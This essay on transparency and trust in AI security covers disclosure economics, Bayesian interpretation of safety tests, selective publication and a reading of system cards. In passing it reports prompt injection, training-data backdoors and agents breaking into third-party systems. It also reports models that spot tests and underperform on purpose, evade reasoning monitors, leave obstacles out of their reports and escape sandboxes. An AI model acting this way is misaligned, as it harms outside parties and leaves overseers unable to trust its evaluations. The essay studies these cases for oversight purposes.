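# Transparency as a basis for trust in AI security

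## Who has to trust whom about AI security

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting others from harm done with or by AI systems. Both depend on what people tell each other. A company that trains a model knows far more about it than a government that has to judge its risks or a hospital that wants to use it, and neither can easily check what the company says. Governments also hold information that companies and citizens want. Politicians, researchers and some of the companies propose transparency as the remedy. How much it helps depends on who learns what and whether they can use it.

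### The two jobs

The first job starts with protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. Training data and the applications that companies build on top of a model need protection too. In *prompt injection*, a common attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI assistant that reads it follows those instructions instead of the user's. In *model poisoning*, an attacker plants bad material in the training data. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later) in models of very different sizes. People had previously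 assumed that an attacker would need to control a large share of the training data.

The second job is to protect everyone else from the model. Someone might use a model to break into a company's network or to get help with a biological weapon. A model might also do damage without being asked, which is mainly a worry with *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party on their own from start to finish.

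Securing a model's weights and protecting people from the model place conflicting demands on what a developer publishes. A detailed account of how the developer guards the weights would help a thief. But if it publishes nothing about what the model can do, the people the model could harm have no way to prepare.

### Disclosure and transparency

A disclosure is a piece of information that one party gives another, in public or in confidence. A party is transparent when those who depend on it can learn what they need to judge it. A company can disclose a great deal without being transparent if it leaves out what those people need to know.

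Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, which is about as large a disclosure as an AI company can make. But outsiders can't learn from the weights alone what risks the company looked for or how people are using the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents an index that scores 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they tell the public. Open developers tend to score better than closed ones overall, but three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are rated as quite opaque. The index counts only public information, so a company that told a regulator everything in confidence could still score badly.

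### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to rely on their word or work without checking all of it. Trustworthiness is actually being reliable, honest and competent in some matter. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that it is a mistake to talk as if trust were the goal, as people often do.

O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is given or withheld by the other party, so nobody can produce it directly. Trust also benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Bernard Madoff's clients, some of them finance professionals, trusted him with billions and lost the money. Other people trust too little. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it was riskier than measles exposed their own and others' children to the disease. A campaign to raise trust in general would have helped these parents but hurt Madoff's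 clients. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

Good information should sometimes lower trust. O'Neill gives the example of a bad report from Ofsted, England's school inspectorate. Parents may come to mistrust the school, and it may struggle to fill its places. Assuming the report is accurate, nothing has gone wrong, because the parents are acting on new information. Similarly, if an AI developer reports that testers got past its model's safeguards, readers should trust the safeguards less, though they may have a little more reason to trust the developer's reporting.

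Polls don't help much in deciding whom to trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. The survey measured attitudes to the two professions, but a patient deciding whether to believe a particular doctor needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may not be able to make themselves trust someone without any evidence of trustworthiness.

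More disclosure may not lead to more trust. By O'Neill's account, Britain and other countries spent twenty or thirty years adding audits, targets and reporting duties, while polls mostly showed trust going down. This is only a correlation, and O'Neill complains that there has been little systematic study of it. Sometimes the institutions really had behaved badly. But O'Neill also blames information that outsiders can't use, such as medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The forms may protect the hospital from a lawsuit, but they do little to help a patient decide whether to go ahead. O'Neill concludes that accountability has two purposes, giving institutions a reason to behave well and helping everyone else judge them, and that evidence that serves one may be useless for the other.

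### What each party knows

Most of the information about AI security originates with the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

A *safety evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One might check whether a model can break into a protected network on its own, whether it goes around a rule that blocks its task, or whether a user can talk it into helping with a weapon. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk, such as tightening security around a model's weights once the model reaches a certain level of hacking skill. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is issued with a specific model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

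The developer writes both documents and often runs the tests as well. UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, lists this among the weaknesses of current oversight. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments want reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exists. The companies hold much of that data.

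They don't hold all of it, though. Roughly, the knowledge divides up like this:

| Party | What it knows | Who needs to know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | What their models can do, test results, incidents (cases where a system caused harm or could have caused serious harm), security practices | Governments, researchers, users, and other companies that run similar systems |
| Governments | Results of their own tests, threats that their security agencies see, where officials use AI | Companies that have to defend themselves, and citizens whom the officials' systems affect |
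| Researchers | New ways to attack or mislead models, flaws in the tests | Companies that can fix the problem, governments that rely on the tests |
| The public | What happens when people actually use the systems, including harm that nobody tested for | Companies and governments, which may otherwise never hear of it |

It is easy to overlook that governments also need to disclose information, because in most discussions of AI transparency they are the ones asking for it. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, has been trying out AI in *prior authorization*, the process of approving a treatment before the insurer pays for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 to get information about the programme (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). A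 patient who wants to know how that system works needs disclosures from the government as much as from the company that built it.

Companies also depend on each other. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that some of the loudest calls for information after the Hugging Face break-in came from inside the industry. Any company that tests its own models for hacking skills would want to know how another company's test got out of control.

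### Trust in the other direction

Outsiders usually can't check a company's claims unless it hands over something it would rather keep. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing US agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing, so companies have to agree to take part. A company that does would let officials examine an unreleased product, and possibly a list of its weak points. It has to trust them not to leak what they learn or lose it to a foreign intelligence service.

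Outside evaluators need the same kind of trust. After the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, on an outside assessment. The company must trust such evaluators with its internal records, and the public must trust them not to go easy on the company. A close working relationship probably increases the company's trust in them but reduces the public's.

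After OpenAI reported that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health statistics portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Charges might be justified, but the inquiry gives the next company that finds such a break-in in its logs another reason to keep quiet if no law requires it to report.

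### From promises to laws, and to governments

In 2023 and 2024 this system relied mostly on voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

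The record since then is patchy. According to Stanford HAI, Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers brought up its public commitments, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That drop probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. The spread between companies is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, roughly what one would expect if each company decides for itself how much to disclose.

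Legislators have started to take that decision away from them. By the end of 2025 both the European Union and California, with its law SB 53, required transparency about the risks of frontier models. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described agents that had hacked real companies as a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Australia followed in November, when Albanese announced that companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (roughly, AI acting against what its developers intended), with legislation due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents,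 and had acknowledged that for now they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone.

National laws have limited reach because agents cross borders easily. The agent that broke into the Australian government's portal belonged to a company in another country, and Australia learned of the break-in only when that company chose to send an email. Agents had also got into American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, but FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reported that Prime Minister Albanese did not know about the other cases when he announced the Australian one. If Washington knew about them by then, the information had not reached him, even though Australia is a close ally.

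Between rivals, the same gap could be dangerous. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally got into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, sees no clear way for one government to convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The company could say it was an accident, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it and would also want to hear from Washington. *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already suggested that the two countries notify each other of such incidents, and spoke of moving from opacity to more transparency between them. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S.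 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The same week, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats. More than 20 governments went further in a joint statement, calling for mandatory testing and independent evaluation and suggesting that UN members explore an international institution that could, among other things, verify what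 states and companies claim. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* noted that neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either.

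## Deciding what a disclosure has to show

An international body could verify claims by states and companies only if the claims were specific enough, and many claims about AI aren't. "Our model is safe" might mean that it refuses dangerous requests, that it can't carry them out, or just that nothing has gone wrong yet. Someone planning a disclosure should first identify what the recipient doubts, then ask what evidence ought to change that person's mind. Readers can ask the same about a published disclosure.

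### Claims that evidence can count against

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way of telling whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to go further and make *verifiable claims*. These are statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false, and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true. The paper sought confidence in proportion to the evidence, which is close to what O'Neill means by well-placed trust, and did not require mathematical proof.

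Their examples of developers' claims vary a lot in how easy they are to check. If a developer promises to follow the data protocols it has specified, an auditor with access to its records could compare them with the protocols. It is hard to say what evidence would show that a developer had broken a promise to act in line with society's interests.

For broad claims, Brundage and colleagues recommended Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a method that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. The engineer splits a broad claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and writes down why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim that a model won't help a stranger make a biological weapon could rest on the model lacking the knowledge or on its safeguards blocking such requests, and these need different tests. Writing out the argument also exposes gaps, such as when a company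 has tested the safeguards only in English but sells the model worldwide.

Promises about future conduct need the same precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework: "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments." A developer could keep that promise without contacting anyone. A checkable version would name the agency, the results it will receive and the deadline.

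Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims can't be made verifiable. Claims that a company has good intentions are probably among them, so readers have to judge those by the company's incentives and record.

### What makes a disclosure informative

Once the claim is definite, a disclosure should change a reader's belief in the claim only if the disclosure is relevant to it, the reader can understand the disclosure, and the disclosure would probably have looked different if the claim were false.

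Many accurate test results are irrelevant to the claim in doubt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns about reports that give results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Such results are evidence about the safeguards but don't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. A result may also not carry over to real use, because the test questions were unlike what users ask or because the model had learned to pass that particular test. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which is a problem for a company trying to show that they lack a dangerous skill.

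Readers also need something to compare a score with. If a report states that a model did better than the average human, it matters whether the humans were virologists or students. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for presenting test results, leaves out any judgement of whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on the jurisdiction and the use. That is reasonable for a general format, but a hospital manager may not know what to do with the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask the developer to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and to show an example question with the model's answer.

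The third requirement is the easiest to overlook. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, its blog post described a review by an internal safety committee. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the post gave no concrete findings and did not describe the tests behind the review. The post may have a little value as evidence, because a terrible finding might have stopped the release. But Google could have written the same words after a reassuring review or a fairly worrying one.

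### A worked example

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a model is safe. The company runs its own test, which 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones pass. The model passes.

Of 1,000 models that look like this one to the reader, about 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe, and 120 of those would pass. Since 760 of the 880 models that pass are safe, the reader should now be about 86% sure that this one is safe. The test raises the reader's confidence by only six points, from 80%, because most unsafe models pass it too.

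Now suppose the company uses a stricter test, which 95% of safe models still pass but only 10% of unsafe ones do. Then 760 safe and 20 unsafe models pass, and a pass raises the belief that a model is safe to about 97%, although in a press release it would look the same as a pass on the first test.

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if safe ÷ chance of this result if unsafe)

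The reader starts at odds of 4 to 1. A pass on the weak test multiplies those odds by about 1.6, and a pass on the strict test multiplies them by 9.5. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that such ratios determine which of two pieces of news is more favourable, whatever the reader believed beforehand. A sceptic who starts at 20% would reach only 28% after a pass on the weak test but 70% after a pass on the strict one. Both readers should therefore prefer the strict test, even though they disagree about the model.

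In practice, readers aren't given these percentages. The pass rate among unsafe models is especially hard to learn, though a company could estimate it by running the test on models it has deliberately made unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that this is why the success rate of attacks, which developers often report, is the wrong number to look at. (In *red teaming*, testers attack a model to find its flaws.) Suppose a team can draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. If the team can instead draw harmful output from 90% of both kinds, a failure doesn't change those odds.

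Kaur also calculates how much more confident a reader should be that a model is safe if it gives no harmful answers on a fixed list of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench. The calculation assumes that a safe model gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one, and that the trials are roughly independent. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100, passing the test raises the confidence of the reader in the example from 80% to about 98%. If it fails on one in 1,000, confidence rises only to 84%. At one in 100,000, confidence hardly changes, because an unsafe model would almost certainly pass too. A short test can therefore be good evidence about common failures but nearly useless for the rare, catastrophic ones that safety frameworks mostly address.

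A claim that a model *cannot* do something is even harder to support, because failing to find a harmful answer is weak evidence for it. A single harmful answer that other testers can reproduce is strong evidence against it.

### Publishing only the passes

The example so far assumes that the company runs its test once and reports the result either way. Suppose instead that it runs the weak test three times, independently, and announces a pass if the model passes at least once. Nearly all safe models would pass at least once, but so would about 94% of unsafe ones. The announcement should then raise a reader's belief that the model is safe from 80% to only about 81%. A reader who doesn't know about the other runs will raise it to 86%.

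This is *selective publication*: a company reports favourable results and leaves out the others, so that the record misleads without a false statement. The damage is clearer next to what the company could have disclosed:

| What the company publishes after three runs | Safe models, out of 800 | Unsafe models, out of 200 | Belief that the model is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It passed", without the number of runs | 800 | 187 | 81% |
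| Three passes out of three | 686 | 43 | 94% |
| Two passes out of three | 108 | 86 | 56% |
| One pass out of three | 6 | 58 | 9% |

A company that reports only "It passed" could be describing any of the last three rows. If its model really passed three times, the company loses a lot by not giving the count.

The best-documented case concerns model quality rather than safety. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, but they disclosed this and supported the claim with data on about two million comparisons. The researchers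 want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many of these a company can test at once. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that similar problems could arise with safety tests.

The 81% figure is something of a worst case because it assumes that the three runs are independent. If the test gave the same result every time, the two extra runs would make no difference and a pass would still be worth 86%. Real cases fall between the two. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 variants of one model need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated tries, depending on how alike the variants are. They also checked 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked just below it on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases the gap was too small to mean much even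 if nobody had hidden anything, so although selective publication matters, a reader should probably worry about ordinary noise first.

A company can also run one test and choose afterwards how to score it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create a result or reverse it. The usual remedy in medicine and psychology is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their method and what they would count as a failure before they see any results. The same paper calls this practice virtually non-existent in AI safety testing. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers state what findings would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they wrote this down in advance.

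Preregistration can help outsiders notice missing results, but it can't show that a test was rigged. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and a public list of planned analyses might have helped outsiders notice what was missing. But Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests themselves, which only independent testing of the cars could have caught.

### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

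A company with three passes out of three gains by publishing the count. Once it does, readers will think less of a company that publishes only "it passed", so a company with two passes may have to publish its count too. Economists call this *unravelling*. In its full form, it implies that companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why a seller who can be vague but can't lie gains nothing by being vague. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because that fetches the best price, so a seller who stays silent must have 99 or fewer. A seller with 99 then does better by saying so than by being taken for someone with fewer, and the same goes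 for 98 and so on down. In the end buyers treat silence as an empty box and "at least six" as exactly six, so the seller might as well give the true number. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them.

Company scores on the transparency index vary widely, which suggests that AI developers are not in this position. If they were, a law against lying would be enough. The argument depends on several premises, and each is questionable when applied to AI.

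Unravelling requires buyers to know that the information exists. They know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. Suppose the company would publish a pass and hide a failure, and the reader thinks there is an even chance that it ran the weak test at all. Silence then lowers the reader's belief only from 80% to 75%, because the company may not have run the test. Publishing a failure would lower it to 33%, so a company that failed does much better by saying nothing, and unravelling stops.

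This can be fixed without publishing the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside companies, includes an option that lets a developer block publication of the findings but still requires it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. If readers know that the test took place and that the company chose to hide the outcome, withholding the result hurts the company as much as publishing a failure would.

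Buyers also have to be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". AI developers make both kinds of claim. The hardest claim to check is that nothing has been left out. Milgrom notes that his proof assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few people outside an AI company could do.

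Even when facts can be checked, there may be too many for the buyer to take in. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Someone with an hour to read a long system card would therefore do better to decide beforehand which results to look up, since the developer will have chosen which ones to put in the summary.

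The argument also assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing, but publishing a bad test result can be expensive later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that reporting risks could lead to lawsuits, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects developers to be reluctant to publish stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate. Outsiders usually can't see these costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models companies that each know their own disclosure costs when nobody else does. A reader then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or is just cautious about legal risk. In the same model, uncertainty about costs can also lead companies to disclose *unfavourable* news. So a company that publishes something embarrassing may be unusually honest, or may have had private reasons for doing so.

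Finally, silence must have no innocent explanation, and in AI security it often has one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how well models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, notes that releasing the exact prompts could help attackers. Releasing them could also spoil the test, because nobody could be sure later models hadn't trained on them. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving the details to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. That seems about right. Security can justify keeping the prompts secret, but it rarely justifies hiding the overall score or the fact that a test took place. Even when a restriction is justified, a company can make its silence easier to interpret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log of what is being withheld and why, who can see it, and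 when someone will reconsider.

Even if all of this held, readers would still have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the game in a laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information had, on average, predicted this correctly. Most people who read about a new AI model get no such feedback.

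Unravelling still works in narrower cases. If a developer reported a certain test for its last model and leaves it out for the new one, readers know that the developer can run the test and was willing to publish the result before. The test may have become too easy to be useful, but the developer could explain that in a sentence. Without an explanation, readers should assume that the result was poor. Large customers and governments can create more such cases by sending every developer the same list of questions and announcing that they will count a blank as a bad answer.

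### What would be enough

How strong the evidence has to be depends on the decision. Being 86% sure may be enough to choose a writing assistant, but a government deciding how to respond to a model that might help someone build a weapon needs to be much more certain. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what a careful recipient could reasonably accept, and no standards body has adopted it.

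| Claim | Recipient | Evidence that would suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model gives no real help with biological weapons" | Government safety institute | Results without safeguards, from testers who tried hard to draw out the skill; scores of human experts on the same tasks; a threshold for concern set beforehand; sensitive details in confidence |
| "Our safeguards hold" | Business customer | An outside team's results on the version for sale, with the number of attempts and hours spent; the same team's results on a model with known weaknesses |
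| "Harmful answers are rarer than one in 1,000" | Regulator | The scoring rule and every result. By Kaur's formula, about 4,600 independent prompts without a harmful answer would make a rate of one in 1,000 ten times less likely relative to half that rate |
| "Our model weights are secure" | Government or insurer | A confidential report from a security firm that tried to steal them; a public statement of what the firm tested and when |
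| "Our model is the best or safest" | Researchers and journalists | Scores for every variant tested, including those the company dropped, with margins of error |
| "We follow our safety framework" | The public | For each release, the test result, the risk level it reached and the action taken, confirmed by an outside auditor |
| "We have left out nothing important" | Any recipient | A list of planned tests, published before the results, with a reason for each one missing from the report |
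| "Our AI doesn't wrongly refuse medical treatment" (from a public insurer) | Patients | How often independent doctors disagree with its refusals in a random sample, compared with refusals by human reviewers |

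## Publishing capabilities and safety test results

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a new model's safety tests from its system card. California law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of the results, and New York law will too from January 2027. Neither law specifies how detailed the summary must be, so a card can satisfy both without giving readers enough detail to tell whether a result is good or bad.

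### What a test report should contain

A reader needs about nine things to make sense of a test result:

| Item | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale | The score belongs to a stronger or weaker model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on during the test | Readers mistake a refusal for a lack of skill |
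| Tools and effort | The software the model could use, the time and money per task, and how hard testers tried to draw out the skill | A half-hearted test makes the model look harmless |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and how many had to succeed | Readers can't tell a reliable skill from a lucky hit |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts or earlier models on the same tasks | Readers have nothing to compare the score with |
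| Uncertainty | The margin of error, and how the testers worked it out | Noise looks like progress |
| Threshold | The result that would have changed the decision, and the date the company set it | The company decides afterwards that its result was fine |
| Result | The outcome of every planned test | Selective publication |
| Decision | What the company did because of the result | Readers can't tell whether the test mattered |

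The model version and its safeguards can change what a test score means. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A hacking test on Fable may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8. That is fine for a customer, who will use Fable with its safeguards, but not for a government worried that someone might steal the model and remove them.

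The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model writes a working attack in 5% of attempts. It will probably fail a task if testers give it only one try. But someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one working attack (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the chance is above 99% with 100 tries. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked. Checking whether an attack worked is often easy in hacking and much harder in biology.

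Baselines should include the highest achievable score. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or about 39%, on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some of those tasks have no solution. The model therefore solved more than 39% of the solvable tasks, but readers can't work out how much more without knowing how many were impossible.

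Readers also need to know which tests could have changed the company's decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts many of its tests by the risk threshold they inform and lists others as "additional informational assessments". OpenAI concluded that both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that Astra was the first model it had released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting this and quotes several results in which the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra. Both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Readers can give such admissions a fair amount of weight, because a company has little reason to invent them.

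A company gives the strongest evidence that it takes its tests seriously when it stops a release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The specific results that led to this decision, and the level required for release, would help readers even more in predicting what OpenAI will do next time.

### Reading one system card

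The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, along with the other figures Anthropic released that week, is good practice material because some of its many numbers support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. That gap of about 150 bugs is far too large to be chance, so readers can conclude that Mythos 5.2 is better at this test. How impressive the gap sounds depends on whether it is reported as 10% more bugs found or 44% fewer missed.

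This result doesn't show that the model would find 90% of *unknown* bugs, because these bugs were public and some may have been in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence on new bugs. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved in scans for vulnerabilities. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so this evidence isn't independent, but it does concern software that people use.

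Next, Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment for running software. It weakened the sandbox on purpose and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
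| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If each model had one try at each scenario, the margin of error on the bottom figure is about ±0.8 points. So Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5.1, but its lead of about four scenarios over Opus 5.5 is too small to rank it higher.

The bigger problem is that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The new model may be less inclined to escape, or it may recognise tests more often and behave accordingly, in which case the rate in real use could be higher. The 3.1% figure is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic acknowledged that the suspicion makes behaviour in the real world harder to predict, and said it also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the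 model's inner workings. It rated the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but the card supports that judgement only as far as the reader trusts the other evidence.

Anthropic also reported about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. The number of blocks could fall because the safeguards stopped fewer harmless requests or because they let more harmful ones through. To tell which, a reader needs to know the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards on each model.

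Biology is harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model defined the CB-2 threshold as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach this threshold. In one set of exercises, teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult task with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

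A reader can conclude that the model saves experts a lot of time but that their plans still weren't very workable. The time savings are based on the opinions of participants and graders, and a comparison group without the model would be a much better baseline. The card also doesn't make clear how close the model came to the threshold, and thezvi asks what higher number would have triggered it. If nobody can say, the threshold is a judgement the company makes after looking at all the evidence. That may be the best anyone can do at the moment, but then the card should present it as a judgement.

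One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of its AI research and development. The card gives an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 re-runs of the estimate came out at 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless concluded in the card that use of the model did not double its progress. The model was probably below the threshold, but with roughly a one in three chance that it wasn't, the estimate doesn't support much confidence either way.

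The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before it sells shares to the public. In the update, it said that it *had* met the threshold. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes *or expects* a given acceleration, and in the filing the company based its decision on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the card could easily have thought the threshold was still some way off. A test report should state beforehand whether the middle of the estimate or the top of the range counts. The top of the range makes more sense for a threshold meant to give early warning.

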